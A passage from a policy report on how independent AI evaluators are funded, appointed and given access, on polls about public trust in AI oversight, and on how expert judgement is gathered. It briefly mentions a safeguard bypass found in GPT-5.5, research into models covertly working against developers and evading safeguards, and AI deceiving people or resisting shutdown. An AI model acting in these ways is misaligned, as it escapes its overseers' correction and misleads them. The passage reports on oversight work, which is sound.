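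Most charities and non-profits have a board that appoints the chief executive, so a minister can't simply dismiss one the way the White House dismissed CAISI's director in April 2026. Informal ties are harder to rule out. In 2025, graduates of GovAI's training programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI. Barnes explains that METR competes with developers for staff because judging a company's safety arguments takes people who understand how it trains its models. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it, but a body that hired nobody with such prospects would probably lack the expertise to find many problems.

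Access matters most to the technical evaluators, and being part of a government doesn't guarantee it. In April 2026 AISI found a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not run the tests needed to confirm this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

For a participation specialist, the choice of questions matters more, since a ministry that hires one to run a panel may fix the question in the contract. The specialists also have views about what the public should decide. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, a senior research fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project, argue for a global citizens' assembly independent of developers and national governments. They may well be right, but a government that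 asks a participation specialist whether to hold an assembly should expect it to be in favour. GovAI's researchers choose many of their own topics, but they also answer a growing number of requests from AI companies writing safety policies and governments writing public policy.

Published criticism is the best evidence that a research body is free to publish. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written in February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

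The table applies the five questions to AISI and to one body of each kind.

| | AISI | GovAI | METR | Connected by Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | UK government | Donations and grants | Donations, some from public bodies; help in kind from developers | Grants |
| Appointments | The government | Its own board | Its own board | Its own board |
| Access to systems | Needs developers' consent | Can do most of its work without unreleased models | Needs developers' consent | Needs no models, but needs experts who can explain them |
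| Choice of questions | Ministers set the remit | Its researchers, who also take requests from companies and governments | Its own staff, within the scope a developer agrees to | Shared with whoever commissions the work |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes many results, but its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements | Publishes its own research | Depends on the agreement; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Depends on the terms of the commission |

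### The pledges of September 2026

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release, without seeing how the developer made it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside "embedded evaluators" ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept to its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models.

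Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down, but thought nobody could rely on a promise to do so unless evaluators inside the company verified it. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a great idea and that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026).

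On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and tries to prevent them from hacking into other systems.
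2. An internal team checks that these controls work and sees that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies are to agree on standards among themselves at regular meetings. The Associated Press found that, by early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they kept their commitments. Both the pledges and the accord therefore left the details to negotiations between each company and the evaluators it invited.

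### What the evaluators got

Publication was the hardest question in those negotiations. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

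Companies' fear of exposing trade secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator may work for several of them. But a fact about how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger. If a developer alone decides which facts are secret, it can remove the evidence that outsiders need to check an evaluation's conclusion.

On 15 October Anthropic announced terms that largely fulfilled Amodei's pledge. Six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted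 content. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms.
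- Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
- Those in the third tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

Anthropic says it needs the approval stage for new evaluators while they learn how its models work. But this also means a new evaluator can't publish unfavorable findings without the company's permission.

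OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are narrower. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out its agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models could work covertly against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. It sets its own priorities within that run.
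- Transluce is spending six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its case. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something it can't establish independently, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. These rules give OpenAI considerable control over the evidence Apollo publishes, but less over its conclusions.

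thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That last omission is the most serious, because such checks were the main purpose of embedding evaluators in the first place. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and intends to give Transluce broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027.

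OpenAI's treatment of its staff may also affect what the evaluators learn. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. METR asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff.

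### Developers' control over their evaluators

Under all these arrangements the developer picks the evaluator. Anthropic's first choice, in September, was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay directly for Faculty's work, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic itself says evaluators should have no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture has many other clients and could survive without Anthropic, but it would still risk losing business if it published a damning report, whereas METR would lose access but no income.

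Developers can also decide what counts as dangerous. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if developers engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. An evaluator might correctly report that a model is below a company's threshold when that threshold is far too high. Anthropic answers part of this objection by saying that the evaluators it already knows control their own methods, criteria and conclusions. They can therefore criticise a threshold, but the company still decides whether to release the model. GovAI's researchers surveyed experts and found general agreement that several parties should set the thresholds.

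A developer can limit evaluators' access or stop using them altogether, as the Associated Press points out, so evaluators who want to stay may soften their findings. METR's experience with Anthropic suggests this needn't happen. METR published criticism of the company's risk report in May, and in October Anthropic gave it more access than it gave any other evaluator. But Anthropic was under heavy public pressure to show that its safety work was credible, and METR's reputation for bluntness helped it do that. A company under less scrutiny might prefer a friendlier evaluator.

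The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its budget from fees on the banks it supervises, but those banks don't choose its examiners and can't send them away. The comparison with banking therefore supports letting developers pay for evaluation, provided that someone else appoints the evaluators. It doesn't support a voluntary system, and Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Some critics argue that private auditors would face conflicts of interest like those in accounting, so only state regulation would be adequate.

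In September, Amodei called on governments to require other leading developers to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and in November he outlined a possible law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators as one of the law's five principles, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development. A law could stop developers from ending evaluators' access whenever they liked. It would not make the evaluators independent if developers could still choose among them, so its drafters will have to decide who appoints them.

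Until such a law exists, a convenor that presents an evaluator's findings to the public should also tell participants who chose the evaluator, who paid for the work and what information the developer withheld. For METR's work at Anthropic, the withheld information would include the models' architecture.

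## Whom the public trusts to judge AI risk, and what changes that trust

Disclosing who chose and paid an evaluator is useful only if people care about its independence. Polls in the US and the UK suggest that they do, since large majorities want independent testing of advanced AI. Most people also have little confidence in the governments that would have to arrange this testing, and many have no opinion of the institutes that already do it.

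### Who should test AI, and who should decide

In 2025 the polling company Gallup asked Americans who should test the safety of AI systems before their release. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 72% named independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company itself. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and at least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government, so the poll doesn't show that people want experts to replace the state. Slightly more respondents, 54%, wanted the government to write rules for AI companies than wanted it to test their systems. Some 53% wanted the companies to agree on shared rules, and only 16% would let each company write its own.

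Many people wanted independent testing of AI before the institutes existed. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a GovAI review of earlier research (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), cites a UK government poll from October 2023 in which 76% of Britons and 73% of Americans agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. Fewer supported an international AI safety institute with government backing (62% of Britons and 52% of Americans).

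By June 2026, 89% of US adults wanted the law to require independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to have authority to block a risky one, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). When asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the company, and 35% were unsure. Americans therefore seem to want outsiders to estimate the risk and the government to decide whether to accept it, though Verasight offered only the government and the company as choices for the final say.

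In a Quinnipiac University poll from late September 2026, 74% of Americans did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A vast majority wanted the government to require companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if that slowed development. Quinnipiac finished its interviews two days before President Trump and the companies signed their voluntary accord, so the poll doesn't measure opinion of it. The accord provides for outside assessment, but without the legal requirement that most respondents wanted.

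Many people in the UK hold AI companies responsible for safety but also want outside oversight of them. In a late 2024 survey of UK residents for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, 58% said the companies developing AI should be most responsible for ensuring that people use it safely, and the same share said an independent regulator should be. People aged 18 to 44 preferred the companies, and those over 55 preferred a regulator. People can hold a company responsible for its product and still distrust it, and 88% of respondents thought it important for the government or regulators, and not just companies, to have the power to stop the use of a seriously harmful product. When the institute polled again in late 2025, 89% thought independent regulation of AI important, as Parker (2025) reports in *Great (public) expectations*.

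The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a pause in advanced AI development, commissioned a survey asking Americans who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents' top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. For guidance on AI safety, respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities, followed by international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists.

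One in five respondents trusted nobody, but the share was 35% among those who had never used AI and 30% among those very concerned about its long-term effects. Some of the most worried people may therefore not believe any expert a consultation's organisers invite.

Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about AI's current abilities. The 15% with the lowest scores most often wanted technology companies to decide about advanced AI, while the 24% with the highest scores preferred scientific organisations. A high score may partly measure exposure to alarming news, because respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. The result therefore may not mean that people trust companies less as they learn more about AI. People who claimed expert knowledge or worked in technology were more open to company involvement than the top scorers.

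### Polls that name AISI or CAISI

Most pollsters ask about "the government" or "independent experts" rather than a particular institute. An exception is a December 2025 YouGov survey for the research organisation Diffusion. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports how British adults in that survey rated institutions that might speak about AI. Independent regulators had the best net score, at +26 (the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one). AISI scored −8 and AI companies −24.

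AISI also had the highest share of people with no opinion, 54%. If everyone else took a side, about 19% viewed it favourably and 27% unfavourably. Stone attributes the low score to obscurity more than hostility, but obscurity doesn't explain why people who had a view were more often negative. Some may have guessed from the name that AISI belongs to the government, which only 18% of the same sample trusted to control AI.

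The comparison with regulators is also unfair to AISI, because people asked about "independent regulators" as a category can imagine a good one. If YouGov had asked about a real regulator, such as Ofwat, which oversees England's unpopular water companies, respondents could have held its failures against it.

Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, the website that promotes the research, reports that 78% of the public want "the AI Security Institute, or similar" to have real powers. The statement respondents chose was that the government should be able to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, with no mention of the institute. The only alternative was to trust leading companies to manage safety voluntarily. The 78% is therefore good evidence against a voluntary system, but not evidence that people would rather strengthen the institute than create a separate regulator, which the House of Commons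 committee proposed in November 2026.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 64% of likely US voters in June 2026 supported putting CAISI into law, while 17% opposed this and 20% were unsure. Support was similar among Republicans (66%) and Democrats (67%). Before answering, respondents were told what CAISI does and that a future administration could weaken or abolish it, and they read one argument for each side. Most were probably judging that description, since they are unlikely to have known about CAISI beforehand. The question didn't ask whether they trusted CAISI, or mention that it might be unable to publish its assessments, as happened that month.

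The following week, Verasight asked Americans whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or Anthropic. Of those surveyed, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Many of them would presumably have picked a side if Verasight hadn't offered that answer, which suggests that many people answer such questions without knowing much about the subject.

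### Party and country

Confidence in a government institute depends partly on who is in government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) tracks the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively:

| | 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 70% | 61% |
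| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 54% | 74% |

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, and Republicans replaced Democrats as the more confident party. Overall confidence changed by only five points, even though confidence among Democrats fell by 20. Confidence in companies shifted in the same direction, but by less. In 2024 the parties were almost equally doubtful that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans were doubtful. Perhaps Democrats had come to associate the industry with the administration.

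Giving both parties seats on a body's board, a common remedy for partisan distrust, may not help much with AI. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the subject and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

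Differences between countries are larger still. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes a 2025 Ipsos survey on whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The international average was 54%. Singapore was highest at 81%, followed by Indonesia at 76%. Great Britain was at 39%, and the US was lowest at 31%. The ranking doesn't show whether Singapore's regulators deserve this trust. People in the most trusting countries were also among the most optimistic about AI, so they may expect less to go wrong.

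People sometimes trust a foreign regulator more than a domestic one. In a separate Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the US and 27% for China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own government (44%). If Britain wants other countries to rely on AISI's results, it shouldn't assume their citizens will object to a foreign tester.

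### What the polls cannot show

Gallup's most popular answer, "independent experts", does not name an institution. One respondent may have pictured a university professor, another a non-profit like METR, and a third a consultancy hired by the developer. These differ greatly in who pays them and who can stop them from publishing, so the 72% does not measure support for any one of them. A real body that takes on the work will also have funders, critics and a record of mistakes, so it will probably be less popular than the general idea of independent experts.

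Wanting a body to act is also different from trusting it. In Stone's survey, 85% of British adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while 80% distrusted the government's ability to control it. Parker reports that 84% feared the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. These views are consistent because only a government can make laws. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% of American voters preferred government-led safety standards, while 24% preferred company-led ones. Respondents who distrusted both could only choose the less bad one or say "not sure".

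Small changes in a survey's wording can matter as much as real differences of opinion. In two spring 2025 surveys cited in Stanford's index, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", while Pew found that 44% trusted it to do so "effectively". Dreksler and colleagues cite two 2023 polls on a federal agency for AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Support among Americans was 55% in the January poll and 70% in the April one. Opinion may have moved, but the April figure also included people who only leaned towards yes. Dreksler and colleagues add that when a pollster presents an argument for each side, the result can depend on how appealing those arguments are. The AI Policy Institute presents such arguments in many of its questions.

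Several sponsors have a cause. The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, the Ada Lovelace Institute wants binding rules, and Stone advises campaigners on which messages win over voters. The Tony Blair Institute has a different aim, and called its report on a UK poll "Building public trust to accelerate AI adoption", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. Stone notes that in that poll, too, a majority thought the government, not companies, should be mainly responsible for making AI safe. This broad answer is probably right because sponsors who want different things all got it, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

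| Poll | Fieldwork | Sample | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | 2025 | US adults | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes US technological leadership |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 25 October to 24 November 2024 | 3,513 UK residents | Public research funding |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, in Parker | Late 2025 | 1,928 UK adults | Ada Lovelace Institute |
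| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | 21 March to 4 April 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries | Ipsos |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Future of Life Institute |
| YouGov, in Stone | December 2025 | 2,911 UK adults | Diffusion, with philanthropic funding |
| Pew Research Center | 17 to 23 February 2026 | US adults | Pew Research Center |
| AI Policy Institute | 10 to 11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | AI Policy Institute |
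| Verasight | 18 to 19 June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Verasight, a polling company |
| Quinnipiac, in Claims Journal | 24 to 27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Quinnipiac University |

### Competence, honesty and concern for the public

Psychologists and management researchers often explain trust with a model that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. In this model, people trust someone they believe is able to do the job, has integrity and wishes them well. For a body that judges AI risk, these qualities are competence, honesty and concern for the public's interest, and it can have any one without the others. People may doubt that a developer's own safety team, however competent, would report a fault if doing so would delay a profitable release.

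Many people doubt that governments are competent to regulate new technologies. In a 2023 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 66% of British and 63% of American adults thought government regulators didn't understand these technologies well enough. People also seem to doubt governments' concern for the public, judging by the 84% who expected the UK government to favour the technology sector. They have similar doubts about companies. When Verasight asked Americans about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% thought the proposals mainly served the companies, and only 9% thought they mainly protected the public.

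Remedying one of these doubts can worsen the other, so it matters which is stronger. Stone thinks people consider the government capable but too close to the industry. A civil servant in one of the focus groups complained that current and former employees of the leading AI companies filled the government's advisory structures. AISI has answered doubts about its competence by recruiting from leading developers, but that civil servant might see these recruits as further evidence of industry influence. AISI can't do without them, so it needs some other way to show that they work for the public, such as rules on their shareholdings and on returning to work for a developer.

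In a 2022 survey across several countries, 47% of respondents had high or complete confidence in their national universities to govern AI in the public's interest, compared with 34% for technology companies. Confidence in security and defence forces was as high as in universities, so secrecy and closeness to the state don't always prevent public trust.

Many independent research bodies are charities, and the British public generally trusts charities. The Charity Commission's *Measuring public trust in charities* (2026) reports an average trust score of 6.5 out of 10 for charities, below doctors (7.1) but above banks (6.2) and the police (5.7). But respondents were probably thinking of charities that run hospices or lifeboats rather than institutes that study algorithms. Trust also depends on the subject. Although the police scored below charities and banks here, Stone found them near the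 top of the institutions that people viewed favourably in a survey about AI.

How a body reaches its decisions also affects trust. The psychologist Tom Tyler identified four things that lead people to accept an authority's decision: they have a say, the decision-maker is neutral, it treats them with respect, and its motives seem honest. Stone cites randomised trials, from policing to tax collection, in which fair treatment made people more willing to accept decisions that went against them. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey, half of respondents did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values, while 27% did.

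Consultation might therefore increase trust. Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that it does, citing Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the introduction of new digital tools for public participation. This is weak evidence that the tools raised trust, because a different party took office in 2016 and the government's early response to Covid-19 won wide praise. Stone is more doubtful about citizens' assemblies and similar forums. They tend to attract people who already engage with politics, and a government that ignores the results can deepen cynicism. On this view, consultation helps keep the trust of people who already have some but is much less likely to win over the rest.

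### Admitting uncertainty and disclosing funders

AISI's staff told the Prime Minister that they were highly uncertain about their own forecast. Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came from vague wording, such as a remark that the true figure might be higher or lower, while numerical ranges reduced trust little.

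The results from van der Bles and colleagues support publishing ranges. An institute could say, for example, how confident it is that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles within a given number of months. But the studies mostly used familiar kinds of statistics with fairly narrow ranges. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred, and a company that dislikes an estimate can use the uncertainty to dismiss it. Publishing ranges for these estimates could well reduce trust more than it did in the studies.

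Disclosing funders can reduce trust even in rigorous research. In a 2012 study, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying both the quality of the trial and the funder. The 269 doctors who replied had less confidence in a trial if a drug company had paid for it, even when the trial was rigorous. Disclosure made them more cautious but didn't help them tell good industry research from bad. A careful evaluator funded by an AI developer should expect the same distrust, which is a practical reason for METR to refuse such payments.

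Disclosure can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. So disclosing a business relationship between a developer and its evaluator doesn't solve the problem. None of these experiments concerned AI, but the same temptation exists in other fields.

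### The precedent of genetically modified food

In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. They labelled it as modified and priced it below ordinary purée, and it sold well. In March, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the government announced that BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably spread to humans. Later that year, American soya arrived with modified and ordinary beans mixed, so shoppers could no longer tell what they were buying. By 1999 the purée had disappeared and the big supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own brands.

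Although BSE was unrelated to genetic modification, it damaged the credibility of the people who said that modified food was safe. The official BSE Inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, since it had sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake. People felt betrayed when the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. Officials would have had less to retract if they had admitted earlier that they weren't sure.

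The soya raised a different objection. Shoppers had chosen the purée and saved money by buying it, but they had no such choice about foods containing the soya, and the main benefits of the new beans went to farmers and seed companies. A food safety test couldn't settle whether that was fair. Similarly, 68% of Stone's respondents expect the wealthiest households and corporations to be the main winners from AI.

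A commentary in IPS Journal argues that most people cannot evaluate the science behind a technology, so they rely on whether they trust the institutions that develop and regulate it. It notes that 37% of Americans thought genetically modified food safe in 2014 and 27% in 2020, although about 88% of surveyed scientists considered it safe. The gap between scientists and the public supports the argument, but the apparent fall since 2014 does not, because the figures match two Pew surveys with different answer options. In 2020 people could say that they didn't know enough, and about a third did. The share who thought the food unsafe also fell, from 57% to 38%.

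Until 2000, Britain's agriculture ministry both looked after farmers' interests and handled much of food safety. Parliament responded to the loss of trust by creating the Food Standards Agency, which no minister runs directly and which has a legal power to publish its advice to ministers. AISI's position is more like that of the old ministry's food officials, because it belongs to a department that also promotes the use of AI. AISI may well resist any pressure to reassure people, but if a model it had tested caused a disaster, the public would have the same reason for suspicion as in 1996.

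### What each side can do to deserve trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which is other people's attitude to a body, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the body itself. The two often don't match. Swindlers rely on people who trust them without good reason, while a competent institute may get little trust because nobody has heard of it. Stone draws on O'Neill to argue that a government should try to deserve trust, by keeping its promises and letting people check its reasoning, rather than try to create it through messaging. Reassurance campaigns tend to backfire, especially with people who are already distrustful and see each one as another attempt to manipulate them.

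An independent body can show its honesty by naming its funders, refusing money from those it evaluates, and publishing unwelcome findings, as METR did about Anthropic. But it can do little about the problems it finds. Stone cites a study of more than 70 countries by Monika Bauhr and Marcia Grimes, who found that exposing wrongdoing where nobody can correct it makes people resigned and less inclined to take part in politics. If evaluators keep reporting dangerous models and no authority acts, the public might respond the same way.

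Governments can supply that authority, and they can bind themselves in ways that a charity cannot:

- A legal duty to publish test results, with narrow exceptions for security, would take the decision away from ministers. CAISI had no such protection when the administration stopped it from publishing.
- Parliamentary scrutiny lets elected opponents of the government question officials in public. It can bring out gaps in an institute's access to models, as it did with Mythos 5.1.
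- Protected appointments stop a minister from removing someone for an unwelcome finding. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, has this protection. The Chancellor needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its leaders. The White House needed nobody's consent to remove CAISI's director.

These safeguards would make an institute more trustworthy even if nobody noticed them. They might do little for its popularity, at least at first, since few people read the statute behind a government body. A new law would also be unlikely to stop public confidence in the institute from changing with the party in power.

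A government should not always want more trust. Distrust is an obstacle when the government wants people to use AI, but it can be a useful warning when the government is trying to make good decisions about risk, because a sceptic is more likely to ask which models an institute hasn't tested.

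## How expert judgement on AI risk is gathered and combined

Governments need expert judgement to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, because nobody can measure it the way AISI can measure how well a model hacks into a computer. Anyone who doubts the result will ask whose judgement it was and how the organisers turned it into a finding. Some experts write a joint report on what the evidence shows, while others give individual numerical estimates that the organisers combine.

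### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known joint report began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where governments agreed they needed a shared account of the science. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

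The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first edition:

1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. Each country that attended the summit nominates someone to an Expert Advisory Panel, as does the UN. Canada nominated its Chief Science Advisor, and Brazil a professor of computer science.
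3. The panel meets at least twice to comment on drafts.
4. A secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits.
5. The chair and secretariat look for consensus. If the panel can't reach one, the chair decides.
6. The panel sees a near-final version. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a longer review for the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups read the whole text. The team of more than 30 writers adopted comments "where appropriate".

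A government can therefore comment through its nominee but can't insist on a change. The UK government took inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's final say protects the text from that kind of bargaining, but it also means relying heavily on one person, who is among the scientists most worried about AI. He did appoint people who disagree with him, including Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, who have argued that AI will change society slowly, as electricity did.

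In 2026, the secretariat consisted of nine AISI employees and five from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to recruit, works with governments to form the panel, and helps make the text suitable for policymakers. It has some influence over which comments the writers notice because it sorts them, but it doesn't decide the findings.

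The rules forbid policy recommendations. This makes it easier for governments with very different policies to take part, since nominees from China, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia are more likely to agree on what a test showed than on what to do about it. (The published list for 2026 doesn't include the US.) The ban also leaves governments to decide which risks to accept. But ministers may finish the report without knowing their options. At a February 2026 event, Bengio suggested that scientists could add a list of policy options and their likely consequences without choosing among them (summarised in Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026).

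The report involves value judgements even though it makes no recommendations. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues consulted widely before narrowing the scope, and wanted to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new panel. Still, a government that read only their report would learn little about unfair treatment by AI.

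That UN panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General, and more than 2,600 people had applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The US objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. The members elect their own chairs and chose Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, so Bengio now leads both efforts. The panel makes no policy recommendations either, and the UN does not review its findings. Its procedure is less settled than the Safety Report's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the founding resolution set no process for agreeing on working methods. The panel's first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), which took about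 three months, recorded "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" among members, presumably meaning "unanimous", and did not say who disagreed or about what.

Joint reports are good at sorting evidence but usually avoid giving probabilities. Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That is honest, but a minister deciding how much to spend on preparations would want to know whether the chance of dramatic acceleration is nearer 2% or 40%. The 2026 edition of their report therefore also drew on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that asks experts for numerical forecasts.

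### Expert elicitation, step by step

Suppose a government wants to know how likely it is that AI will help someone cause a long power cut. A full elicitation has six steps:

1. **Choosing the experts.** The organisers need people who know different parts of the problem: AI models, criminal hackers and the power grid. They should write down their criteria before inviting anyone, or they may be tempted to pick people whose answers they can guess.
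2. **Defining the event and the date.** "A major AI cyberattack" means something different to each expert. A better question asks for the chance that, before 1 January 2031, an attack in which AI found or exploited the flaw will cut off power to at least a million people in Britain for 24 hours.
3. **Private estimates.** Each expert answers alone, so that nobody defers to the most senior person in the room. Organisers often ask for a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, with reasons.
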